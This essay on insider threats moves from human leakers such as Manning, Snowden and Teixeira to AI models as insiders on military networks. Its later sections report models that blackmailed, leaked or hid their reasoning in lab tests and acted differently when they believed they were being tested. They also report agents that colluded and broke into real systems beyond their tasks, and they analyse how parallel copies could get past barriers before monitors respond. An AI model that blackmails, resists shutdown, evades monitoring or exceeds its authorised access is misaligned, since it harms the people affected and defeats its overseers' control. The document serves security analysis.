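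Investigators do seem able to identify a suspect from records. The affidavit against Brinksman cites database logs, badge swipes and phone records, according to Khaleej Times' *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend's Substack* (2026). The FBI says that no more than six people had visited the newsletter from the government facility, and that only Brinksman had also opened all five reports. This use of logs is much more precise than the quarterly reviews of Manning's time. But investigators identified him as a suspect only by matching his reading to articles that had already appeared.

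The Air Force had such records on Teixeira as well. An audit of his activity showed prosecutors the hundreds of documents he had opened since February 2022. The records existed throughout the leak, but the people who might have acted on them relied on what a colleague happened to see over his shoulder.

The time to arrest fell from fourteen months for Teixeira to 26 days for Rahman, probably mostly because of where their documents went. Teixeira's stayed in a small private group for most of the fourteen months, while Rahman's were on public social media within a day. After each leak became widely known, the FBI took about a week to arrest Teixeira and more than three weeks to arrest Rahman, who was abroad. These figures don't show whether monitoring got faster or slower.

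Prosecutions also give a biased picture. If a supervisor notices an odd search and locks the account the same day, there may be nothing to prosecute or announce, so the public would rarely see monitoring succeed. A rise in arrests could equally reflect more leaking, better detection or a government keener to prosecute. Kash Patel, the FBI director, has called protecting secrets a top counterintelligence priority.

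Laatsch's case is the hardest to square with the idea that the system now catches people early. He worked in the division responsible for detecting insider threats, and ClearanceJobs described him as a "watcher" who broke trust. The FBI began its operation after receiving a tip, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*.

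## Why none of the leakers reached weapons or command

None of the insiders in the cases so far took control of a weapons system or gave an order that troops obeyed. The table covers the insiders about whom the most is public and leaves out people still awaiting trial. The fourth column gives the time from the first known misuse to the point when the authorities had a suspect or, in the last two rows, saw the damage.

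| Insider | Role and network | Amount taken | First taking to discovery | Official finding on harm | Action on systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manning | Army analyst, SIPRNet | about 250,000 cables, over 490,000 war records, smaller sets | 5 months | potential "serious damage" in Afghanistan | ran an unauthorised download program |
| Snowden | NSA contractor and administrator, NSANet and JWICS | about 1.5 million documents, on the government's estimate | 11 months | "tremendous damage" | crashed servers by mistake, used colleagues' logins |
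| Teixeira | Air National Guard technician, JWICS | about 300 photographs, plus typed extracts | 14 months | no assessment published | none known |
| Schulte | CIA developer, the agency's own network | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | about a year | "catastrophic" | restored his own privileges, deleted logs |
| Walker | Navy communications specialist, cipher keys | key lists over many years | about 17 years | possible "war-winning implications" | none known |
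| Martin | NSA contractor | about 50 terabytes, not all classified | two decades | no proof that he shared any of it | none charged |
| Rahman | CIA analyst, Top Secret workstation | two documents | 26 days | none published | deleted his own work |
| Das | Army Reserve contractor, personnel system | nothing | when the system failed | about $2.6 million to repair | planted a logic bomb |
| Akhter brothers | contractor's engineers, agency databases | 1,805 files, about 5,400 logins | when the systems failed | some data lost for good | deleted about 96 databases |

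The findings on harm are mostly judgements about risk, often by people with a stake in them. The House Intelligence Committee's *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) described "tremendous damage" but said that its full scope remained unknown. When Judge Jesse Furman sentenced Schulte, he said he had no doubt that the damage was "massive" but thought nobody would ever know its full extent, according to Fortune (2024). The bill for repairing the damage Das did is one of the few measured losses.

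Several things could explain why no weapon appears in the table. The insiders' accounts may not have given them control over weapons. Military orders may require more than a message on a network. One person may be unable to do much alone. Or the insiders may not have wanted control of anything. These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different expectations about an insider who did want control.

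### Accounts that could read but not order

Manning's case fits this explanation best, since she could read millions of records but could only ask officers to stop helping the Iraqi police.

Benjamin Bishop's case shows the same gap between access to secrets and control of weapons, at a higher level of secrecy. Bishop, a retired Army lieutenant colonel, worked as a contractor at US Pacific Command with a Top Secret clearance, according to *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the Defense Department of 209 people who committed espionage or related offences. He began an affair with a Chinese graduate student and gave her classified information that included nuclear war plans and details of early-warning radars. A judge sentenced him to just over seven years in prison. Bishop knew something about how the United States might fight a nuclear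 war, but he had no power to start one.

The explanation is weaker for insiders such as Snowden, Schulte and Muneeb Akhter, whose accounts let them do more than read. Everyone in the table who damaged a working system, on purpose or not, had an administrator's account or wrote the system's code. Read-only access confined analysts to disclosure, but whether administrators went further depended on what they chose to do. As far as public evidence shows, none of their accounts gave access to a system that fires weapons.

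### Commanders, codes and crews

An order to fire has to come from someone the crew recognises as entitled to give it, in a form the crew can check, and the crew has to be willing to carry it out. A leaker who emailed an order to an artillery battery would have got nowhere. A cleverer forger might have impersonated the battery's commander, but would still have had to get past whatever authentication the unit used, and a crew that doubted the order could have rung headquarters.

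How strictly units verify orders is mostly secret and probably varies. No public evidence suggests that anyone in the table tried to forge an order, so their cases don't test these checks. The checks would probably have stopped Teixeira. It is less certain that they would stop a patient administrator who had read a commander's messages for a year and could send one from the commander's own account.

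The arrangements for nuclear weapons are better documented. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), only the President can authorise their use. If warning systems detected an attack, the President would hold an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense, the head of Strategic Command and others. Military advisers may give their views, but they must then transmit and carry out the President's order.

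The President identifies himself to the Pentagon with codes on a card he carries, and the military then sends a coded message to the crews, who check it against their own codes. In a missile launch centre, two officers have to act together. The codes are kept on cards and in locked safes, not in a shared folder, and a login to SIPRNet or JWICS doesn't let its holder take part in any of these steps.

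These rules do much more to stop an unauthorized person from ordering a launch than to stop the President from ordering one unwisely. Several people have to carry out a launch, but only the President can order it. The Congressional Research Service notes that General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, described his own job as giving advice.

An insider could also try to corrupt what decision-makers see, which would not require forging anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on nuclear communications cites an estimate that 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space support the President's authority, and the Defense Department is replacing many of them. One account is unlikely to open them all, but many technicians and contractors must have access to some part, and people like them appear in the table. A false reading from one sensor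 would still have to hold up against readings from others, and officers would have to believe it. Nobody in the public cases got far enough to test whether this could work.

### Copying alone and acting with others

One person can copy far more than they can read. Manning copied 251,287 cables in under two weeks, but reading them at one a minute for eight hours a day would have taken her about 520 days. She left the reading to WikiLeaks, journalists and the public, and Snowden handed his documents to reporters. An insider looking for a weakness in a weapons system among that many documents would have needed help or a rough idea of where to look.

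Spies often had help. Herbig counts 62 offenders who had no security clearance when they started, and 21 of them worked with someone who had access to classified information. One of the 21 was Gwendolyn Myers, who never had access herself. Her husband, a State Department analyst, memorised information or brought home notes and sometimes documents, and she transcribed the material for Cuban intelligence over many years.

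Partnerships like these are small, and their members only have to pass on information. Taking over an airbase or a warship would need many more people, and any of them might report the plan. Adrian Lamo reported Manning, and Walker's former wife reported him. Tips made up 22 to 33 per cent of the known methods of detection in each of the three periods Herbig studied.

If each person an insider approached had a one in ten chance of going to the authorities, a plan with one accomplice would stay secret nine times in ten, but a plan with ten accomplices would stay secret only about a third of the time. The real chance of someone reporting the plan is unknown, and probably higher for a plan to seize a weapon than for a plan to sell documents, since more people would be horrified by it.

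Insiders need accomplices much more for things that people operate than for software. Das worked alone, and Muneeb Akhter needed little help from his brother. If one account can operate any weapons, the shortage of accomplices would not protect them.

### What the insiders wanted

Manning wanted the public to see the documents she leaked, and Snowden said he wanted the same. Teixeira wanted to impress his friends, and Walker wanted money. The insiders who deliberately damaged or altered systems had all recently had setbacks at work. Schulte had lost some of his privileges, Das had lost a contract, and the Akhters had lost their jobs. They targeted systems they could easily reach, and none of them appears to have wanted to command anything.

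Herbig's larger group is similar. Her coders assigned each of the 209 offenders a main motive. Among the 67 who began after 1990, the figures were:

| Main motive | Share of offenders |
|---|---|
| Money | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 35% |
| Resentment, usually about a job | 15% |
| Wish to please someone | 10% |
| Recognition | 1% |

Herbig's categories of motive don't include wanting control of forces or weapons. The coders worked from published accounts, not interviews, and she warns that spies who have been caught tend to describe their motives generously. A more serious limitation is that the database contains only people who committed espionage or related offences, so an officer who tried to seize a missile but passed no information to anyone would not be in it. The category is missing partly because of what the researchers set out to collect.

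Hassan Abujihaad's case is the hardest to explain by motive alone. He was a signalman on a US Navy destroyer and supported violent jihad. Around the time of al-Qaeda's attack on the USS Cole in October 2000, he began writing to an Islamist website run from London and described with approval how the attack had frightened officers. A later raid on the home of the website's founder turned up a disk with his battle group's planned route to the Persian Gulf, weaknesses in the ships' defences and the best places to attack. A jury found that Abujihaad had supplied the classified information. A judge sentenced him to ten years but set aside a second conviction, for supporting terrorists.

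This sailor served on an armed ship and seems to have wanted an attack on the fleet, but he disclosed a plan rather than try to use the ship's weapons. He may have seen no way for a signalman to use them, which would support the explanations based on access and command. He may also never have considered it, or may have preferred to leave the danger to others. One case cannot settle the matter, but it suggests that wanting military harm is not enough to make an insider try for control.

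For nearly everyone else, the simplest explanation is that they had no motive to reach weapons or command. This explanation also matters most for any prediction, because if no leaker tried to reach a weapon, the leaks are poor evidence about what would have happened to one who did.

### What a count of zero can rule out

Statistics gives a way of measuring how poor the evidence is. The earlier calculation for three leakers works for any number of trials, *N*. If *p* is the chance that a trial ends in a seizure of control, the chance of seeing no seizures at all is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, because any larger *p* would make a count of zero more surprising than that. Taking logarithms gives

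*N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*N*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The obvious trials are years of service by cleared people, but official counts of those people differ. The Government Accountability Office's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) gives about 5.4 million in October 2022, including people eligible for sensitive positions whether or not they see classified material. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) uses a narrower count. It lists 4,243,937 people eligible for classified information on 1 October 2019, of whom 2,949,756 had access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* reports that the eligible population fell from 5.1 million in 2013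 to about 4.25 million in 2015. Four million is therefore a cautious round number.

About thirteen years passed between Manning's first downloads and Teixeira's arrest. The table gives rule-of-three upper bounds for that period and then for smaller groups, assuming zero seizures throughout.

| Who counts as a trial | Number of trials | 95 per cent upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million cleared people over 13 years | 52 million person-years | 6 in 100 million per person per year |
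| GAO's wider group over 13 years | 70 million person-years | 4 in 100 million per person per year |
| Only people with actual access, over 13 years | 38 million person-years | 8 in 100 million per person per year |
| All the offenders in Herbig's study | 209 people | 1.4 per cent per offender |
| Those who had a clearance when they began | 138 people | 2.2 per cent per offender |
| Those with a clearance who began after 1990 | 37 people | 8 per cent per offender |
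| Insiders known to have tried to seize control | none | no bound below 100 per cent |

The choice of official count hardly matters, since the first three bounds all lie between 4 and 8 in 100 million. These bounds are less reassuring than they look because the cleared population is so large. A rate at the bound would produce an average of three seizures in thirteen years, or roughly one every four years, and there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in that time.

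Nearly all cleared people never turn against their employer, so their good behaviour is weak evidence about those who do. The chance that a cleared person seizes control is the product of three chances: that the person turns, that someone who has turned tries for control, and that the attempt succeeds. The number of cleared people puts an upper limit only on this overall chance. The number of known offenders limits the product of the last two chances, but much more loosely, at about 2 per cent per offender. Neither number limits the chance that an attempt succeeds.

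If one cleared spy in a thousand tried to seize control, and every attempt succeeded because there were no effective barriers, the chance of seeing no seizure among 138 spies would still be 87 per cent. With perfect barriers it would be 100 per cent. A count of zero would then be only about 1.15 times as likely with perfect barriers as with none, which is almost no evidence either way. If one spy in twenty tried, the chance of seeing no seizure without barriers would be less than one in a thousand, and a count of zero would be strong evidence that the barriers work. The strength of this evidence therefore depends almost entirely on how many insiders tried, and there is no sign in the public cases that any did.

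The calculation also treats everyone alike, although a missile officer is far better able to reach a weapon than a clerk with a Secret clearance. The count of zero also depends on what counts as a seizure. Herbig mentions the attacks at Fort Hood in Texas and the Washington Navy Yard, after which officials came to discuss domestic attacks as insider threats. In both attacks an insider shot colleagues, but neither gunman took over a weapons system or gave troops an order. The count is still zero under the definition used here, but it would not be if it included all armed violence by insiders.

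### Cases missing from the count

Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly more espionage cases than the public knows of, and still more that nobody has uncovered. Some known cases stayed hidden for a long time. Marta Velazquez, a lawyer who worked for several government agencies, began working for Cuban intelligence in 1983, but the public learned of it only in 2013. She also recruited Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba and reported to Havana for 17 years.

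Spying careers seem to be getting shorter. Of the spies who began before 1980, 37 per cent spied for five years or more, compared with 18 per cent of those who began after 1990, and Herbig calls the trend heartening. Part of the trend may exist only because the data cover just the spies who were caught. Someone who began in 2005 and was still spying undetected in 2015 was not in the database, so the recent group is bound to contain fewer long careers than it eventually will.

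Not all of the spies missing from the record weaken the comparison. Adding a spy who copied documents for thirty years and never touched a weapon would make seizures of weapons or command look rarer. A hijacked missile battery would also be much harder to hide than a copied file. The missing cases that would weaken the comparison are less conspicuous, such as an altered target list that everybody took for a clerical error, or an attempt that a guard or a password stopped early.

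Secrecy could hide that second kind even when the government knows of it. Herbig explains that prosecutors often accept a plea to a lesser charge, partly to keep classified information and counterintelligence methods out of open court. The lesser charge can be as mild as mishandling documents. An attempt to tamper with a weapons system might therefore appear in public as a mishandling case, or never reach court. There is no evidence that this has happened, and a large plot would probably have leaked by now, but an attempt by one person might not have.

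Coups are missing for a different reason. The officers who carry them out already have troops who obey them, so they don't need to break into a network, and nobody would think of them as leakers. In July 1944, German officers who believed their bomb had killed Hitler sent out orders under Valkyrie, a genuine plan for putting down unrest. Troops in Paris arrested the SS and the security police, and a battalion in Berlin sealed off government buildings until its commander spoke to Hitler by telephone and changed sides. The plotters got that far because several held senior posts in the army and because their orders looked real for a few hours. A count of cleared analysts and technicians leaves out such officers, although they are the insiders with the best chance of turning an army's weapons on its own government.

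## AI models as insiders, 2024 to 2026

According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, AI models have worked on US classified networks since late 2024, when Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for such work. Anthropic's model, Claude, sorted through large amounts of raw information and summarised it for staff. This is close to what the Army employed Manning to do, and it needs the same kind of wide access to files.

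The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic over contract terms and moved to other suppliers. In 2026 it signed agreements with eight other companies to put their AI products on classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the move was complete, according to Vincent's (2026) *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. By then, staff were using OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in Maven, a system that organises military intelligence and other data. The Pentagon has said that it has stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report relayed in Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da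 Anthropic*.

The agreements cover two of the department's security levels. Impact Level 6 is for information up to Secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Impact Level 7 is for more sensitive material. The best-known user figures are for a different system, GenAI.mil, which handles only unclassified work. More than 2 million people used it in one week, according to Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). The Pentagon's top AI official said that only about 80,000 people in the department had used AI before GenAI.mil opened, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. These figures show how quickly the military took up AI, but little about how many people use it with classified files.

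A person interviewed by Scientific American said Claude was not connected to "effectors", so it could not launch a weapon or do anything else in the physical world. It appeared only in certain tightly controlled places, on top of existing software. The BBC's sources said analysts using Maven gave satellite images and drone footage to language models, which helped identify targets and write summaries for senior officers. A false report from a model in that position could influence a strike, even though the model cannot order one.

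### Where human and AI insiders differ

Two attempts to apply insider thinking to AI reach rather different conclusions about how far the comparison holds. Martin formerly ran the British government's protective security agency, and Mercer researches AI at the Alan Turing Institute in London. For Martin and Mercer, what makes a person an insider is a betrayal of trust that could do harm, and they say the definition also covers AI if "entity" replaces "person". They then compare the two kinds of insider on several traits:

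| Trait | Human insiders | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Some know that they are doing wrong, others don't | Harm can come from the design, from the instructions, or from behaviour that nobody planned |
| Outside influence | A foreign state can recruit or coerce them | An outsider can feed them instructions |
| Concealment | The best may never be found | Possibly harder to detect, because they work fast and people find their behaviour strange |
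| Timing | Most turn after they join | They may arrive with a harmful tendency, or develop one after new data or changed instructions |
| Access | Tends to grow with time in the job | Usually large from the start |
| Physical ability | Can handle objects and attack people | Mostly have to act through other systems |
| Accountability | Can face prosecution | Unclear who answers for the harm |

AI models have broad access from the start because organisations use them to process more material than people can. Martin and Mercer add that a model's training data may include every publicly known insider case. A model could therefore have learned how investigators caught Manning and Schulte, though it may not be able to use that knowledge to conceal its own actions.

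Martin and Mercer are more sceptical about intention. In one experiment they cite, a language model acting as a stock trader used a tip despite being told that the company disapproved of using it, then hid its reasons from its manager. A human employee would understand that disapproval as a prohibition. They think the model may only have been pursuing its stated goal of making money, without anything like a human intention to deceive. The distinction may matter little to an employer, since the trade and the false report happened either way, but it matters more for predicting the next case. Grievance and debt are warning signs in a person and have no clear equivalent in a model. Martin and Mercer also concede that psychology has more than a century of research on people and nothing comparable on AI systems.

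### "Functionally indistinguishable"

The June 2026 memorandum by Pistillo and three co-authors comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Pistillo and colleagues reduce insider risk to two elements, authorised access and actions that can damage national security, whether deliberate or not. AI models now have authorised access. In laboratory tests they have leaked information, blackmailed people, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Some have also tried to gain extra access secretly or to disable the tools that monitored them. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people.

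If "functionally" refers to the result, this is mostly right. A leaked list of informants endangers the same people whether a person or a model leaked it, and a deleted database is lost either way. The official definition of an insider threat includes harm done "unwittingly", so intent doesn't matter here. Pistillo and colleagues cite accidents outside the laboratory, including one in which an AI coding tool deleted a software company's database. Snowden caused a similar accident when his failed update cut several NSA sites off from the network.

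The phrase fits models poorly on the traits where Martin and Mercer find that they differ from human insiders. A model cannot carry a disc out of a secure facility, and the threat of prison would not deter it as it might an airman. Martin and Mercer suggest deterring outsiders instead, by persuading hostile states that any attempt to plant or manipulate a model will fail. An outsider may also be able to redirect a model during a single task by inserting an instruction, whereas a foreign intelligence service usually needs some time to recruit an analyst. Models and human insiders may do the same harm, but security staff would need different methods to prevent it.

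Pistillo and colleagues point out that most official definitions of an insider refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so existing programmes may not cover AI models at all. They say the risk from models may therefore be higher than the risk from staff. This distinction fits poorly with their conclusion, which calls models "functionally indistinguishable from human personnel". They could reasonably reply that the danger is the same in kind and only the safeguards differ, but their conclusion is about the models themselves. Nothing in the memorandum supports it, and they acknowledge that misbehaviour in contrived tests does not necessarily mean that models will misbehave in use.

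The memorandum's practical proposals do not depend on the phrase. The authors want the government to:

- test each model for misuse of its access, in the circumstances where it will work;
- monitor it continuously once it is in use, and report and block harmful actions promptly;
- add controls that would prevent harm even if the model got past the tests and the monitoring.

They also want a list of behaviours that would disqualify a model from access, much as some conduct costs a person their clearance.

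Vetting would work differently for a model. Martin and Mercer offer only loose equivalents of the background checks on a person, such as treating the document a developer publishes about a model as its CV, or the model's country of origin as its nationality. But models are easier to vet in one respect, because testers can quickly put a model through the same temptation a thousand times, which nobody can do with an applicant for a clearance.

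Test results would soon go out of date. Maven's users switched from Claude to ChatGPT and Grok within months, and a test of one model is weak evidence about its replacement. Martin and Mercer add that an update can change a model already in use, which supports the memorandum's demand for checks for as long as a model is in use. Monitoring would also help only if someone acted on the results. The State Department's server recorded Manning's downloads, but nobody looked for misuse until after her arrest.

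Apollo Research has a stake in the kind of testing it recommends. But the strongest of the three recommendations is for controls that work even when testing fails, and it is also the least favorable to testers.

### Anthropic's experiment with 16 models

The best-known laboratory evidence comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which Pistillo and colleagues cite as evidence of blackmail and leaking. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers the role of an agent with access to a fictional company's email. They then set up a conflict, such as a company plan to replace the model or to change strategy in a way that went against the model's assigned goal.

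In the main blackmail test, the model learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and was going to shut the model down that afternoon. It could threaten to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him 96 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent. In another test, someone from a rival company asked for confidential technical drawings and the rival's aims matched the model's assigned goal. Models from every developer leaked the drawings or otherwise acted against the company in at least some runs.

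The setting was highly artificial. The researchers deliberately ruled out milder responses, so a model had to either fail or do harm, and they put the executive's secret among a handful of emails, where it was hard to miss. A real inbox would hold thousands of messages, and a real employee could complain to someone. The rates therefore estimate how often a model does harm when its only alternative is failure, but not how often models face that choice in real use. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

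Even the laboratory rates are difficult to interpret. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The model may behave better when it thinks someone is watching, or it may see no harm in threatening a person it takes to be invented. Either way, testers need to know what a model believes about its situation before they can rely on a test in which it behaves well.

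Explicitly telling models not to do such things helped, but in one test it cut the blackmail rate only from 96 to 37 per cent.

Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onwards do not blackmail anyone in this test. The drop from 96 per cent suggests that training can remove a particular behaviour. It is weaker evidence about insiders in general, because the test is public, newer models are better at recognising tests, and the result covers one developer's models in one situation. The events of 2026 involved a different kind of behaviour.

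### Breaches during tests in 2026

In most of the known incidents, a company was testing its own agents (AI models that use software tools to take actions), and the agents reached real systems outside the test.

The largest incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack. According to an August 2026 investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR thought the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored.

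The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. In 2025, Martin and Mercer could still write that AI systems generally did not interact with one another. They also suggested having models from different companies check each other's work. The July attack makes such checks look less dependable, although all the agents involved came from the same developer.

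Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest test dated from April, about three months before the disclosure. In one case the model published a harmful software package in a public library, and 15 real systems downloaded it. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* reports that the package was available for about an hour. One of the 15 systems was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to examine them.

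In a smaller case, Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form, and when the copy did not work, the model went to the real website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code nella rete del Pentagono per due mesi, Accenture nega*. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic said its agents may look for another route when something blocks them, especially if their instructions are ambiguous. That explanation is plausible for the visa forms and would partly explain the hacking cases too.

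The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how often an agent goes beyond its task in this way, using a simulation that put no real system at risk. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, unprompted, in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent. The testers had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, so the public version should do this less often. But the results without safeguards are relevant to the military, which might well want a model with fewer of them for its own cyber operations.

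Unlike Manning, Snowden and Teixeira, who mainly copied files from networks where they had accounts, these agents broke into computers they had no permission to use. Part of the difference comes from the tests, which asked the agents to hack. Agents asked to summarise intelligence reports might behave differently. The agents were insiders only in relation to their developers. Hugging Face had never trusted OpenAI's agents with anything, so it experienced this as an attack from outside.

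### An agent on a Pentagon network

The closest case to an AI insider in government became public on 29 October 2026 and is disputed. WIRED, citing unnamed sources, reported that a contractor from the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a Defense Department system. The system, which several intelligence agencies use, runs on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, and holds sensitive but unclassified information, according to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says*.

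The contractor reportedly gave the agent their own administrator login so that it could write code and set up servers. The agent worked for two months before anyone identified it, and in that time it appears to have sent the contractor's passwords and a map of the network to an outside website that a government agency had already flagged as risky. The department then closed the gap that had let the agent in. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the website's weakness to steal what the agent had sent, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*.

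Accenture said an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit, but it did not name the investigators or say clearly whether it was denying the connection itself. The Pentagon declined to comment. The account therefore rests on WIRED's sources, whose description is more specific than Accenture's denial.

If WIRED's account is accurate, the agent met the official definition because its authorised access led to harm, even if the contractor had no right to pass that access on. There is no sign that the agent was misaligned. It disclosed the passwords while doing the work the contractor had given it. Its case is closer to that of Pho, who took NSA files home to work on them, than to that of Snowden, who persuaded colleagues to give him their logins. The agent was given its login without having to ask.

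WIRED found no indication that hackers had got into a classified system, but Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, pointed out that they could reach one indirectly. Developers often test software on NIPRNet before moving it to SIPRNet or JWICS, and code could behave normally in testing and do harm after the move. There is no evidence that this happened here, but Das's logic bomb in the Army Reserve's personnel system worked on the same principle. The obvious defence would be to review the code carefully before each move.

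### Mythos and the classified systems

As far as is publicly known, none of these incidents took place on a classified network. A model has found weaknesses in classified systems, but with the government's permission. In 2026 American intelligence agencies worked with Anthropic to test Mythos, the company's most capable hacking model, against highly sensitive government computers to find flaws before an enemy did, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026).

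Senator Mark Warner told a congressional hearing in June that the director of the NSA had described the result of a government test of Mythos to him. The model, he said, "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". An unnamed American official told the Associated Press that the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) also reports an official's statement that this was a test and not a breach from outside.

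The two versions differ on the most important point, whether the model broke into the networks or only found weaknesses in them. Finding a weakness is much easier than exploiting it, reaching sensitive data and leaving undetected. Warner was repeating what someone had told him, and the official had a reason to play the result down. Even if the official is right, a model with the right access could, within hours, list weak points in some of the government's best-protected networks. None of the three leakers is known to have had a comparable list.

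## How a model's speed and number of copies change the comparison

A model could read the cables that Manning leaked in less time than she took to copy them. Thousands of copies of a model can also run at once, the copies are much alike, and some models can break into computers they were not meant to reach. These differences are reasons to doubt that the limits on Manning, Snowden and Teixeira would hold for a model, though some matter less than they seem to.

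### Reading 251,287 cables

WikiLeaks said the State Department cables contained 261,276,536 words, in a statement that appears in Defence IQ's *Cablegate secret US embassy cables*. A news article on the release, *#cablegate*, gives the same figure, but its writer probably took it from WikiLeaks. The average cable was therefore about 1,040 words long. At 250 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, one cable takes about four minutes and the whole set about 17,400 hours, or almost nine years of reading eight hours a day, 250 days a year. The earlier figure of 520 days allowed one minute per cable, which is only enough time to skim it.

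Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English averages roughly four tokens for every three words, so the cables come to about 348 million tokens. The table uses an assumed reading speed of 100,000 tokens a minute for one instance, or running copy, of a model.

| Reader | Assumed speed | Time for all the cables |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 250 words a minute | about 17,400 hours |
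| One instance of a model | 100,000 tokens a minute | about 58 hours |
| A thousand instances sharing the work | 100,000 tokens a minute each | about 3.5 minutes |

Real speeds vary a good deal with the model and hardware, but a thousand instances running at a tenth of the speed would still finish in about 35 minutes.

Manning left WikiLeaks and the newspapers to sort the documents, but a model could sort them itself. It might, for example, find the few cables that together identify an informant, even if none of them names him. It could also look for a flaw in a weapons system without the help a human insider would have needed.

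If a model wrongly flagged one cable in every hundred, it would produce about 2,500 false leads, and ten cables that mattered would be hard to spot among them. But a single instance could reread all 2,500 in about 35 minutes, so the errors would slow it down only a little unless it made the same mistakes on the second reading.

A better reply is that a model can read only what the server gives it. If administrators let an account open no more than 500 documents a day, the cables would take more than 16 months to collect, however many copies shared the work. But the military wants models for this kind of bulk reading, and a cap low enough to hinder a thief would make a model useless for it. A model's ordinary work would also look a lot like Manning's download, so its job could hide misuse, as Snowden's did.

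### Many attempts at once

Most human insiders worked alone or with one or two others. If a military gives every office the same model, it has something like one employee at every desk, who could try to misuse their access in every office on the same afternoon.

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, explain why this might matter. They point out that when it is easy to check whether an answer works, it can make sense to try an enormous number of answers, since only one has to succeed. They were thinking mainly of research, such as code-breaking, but getting past a computer's permissions is a similar problem, because whoever tries it usually finds out straight away whether it worked.

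Suppose each attempt to get past a barrier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. A person who tries ten times has about a 1 per cent chance of getting through. If a thousand copies of a model try once each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent.

This assumes that the failures go unnoticed. Suppose that each attempt also has a 1 in 100 chance of setting off an alarm, and that staff shut down every copy at the first alarm. Each attempt is then ten times as likely to set off an alarm as to succeed, so the chance that a success comes first is only about 1 in 11, or 9 per cent, no matter how many copies there are. More copies help the model only if many attempts can happen before staff respond. If all thousand copies try within a minute and staff take an hour to respond, the chance of success is again 63 per cent.

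The staff's response time therefore matters more than the number of copies, and past responses have been slow. The Army took five months to learn about Manning, and OpenAI needed a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

An automatic cut-off could act in seconds, but it would also interrupt legitimate work. If a thousand instances each made a thousand harmless requests a day, a detector that wrongly flagged one request in 100,000 would shut the whole system down about ten times a day. Staff would soon be tempted to disable the cut-off.

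Generous and colleagues write that no theory predicts what breakthroughs 100,000 AI agents could make on a supercomputer, and they conclude that the government has to try it and see.

### The same disposition in every copy

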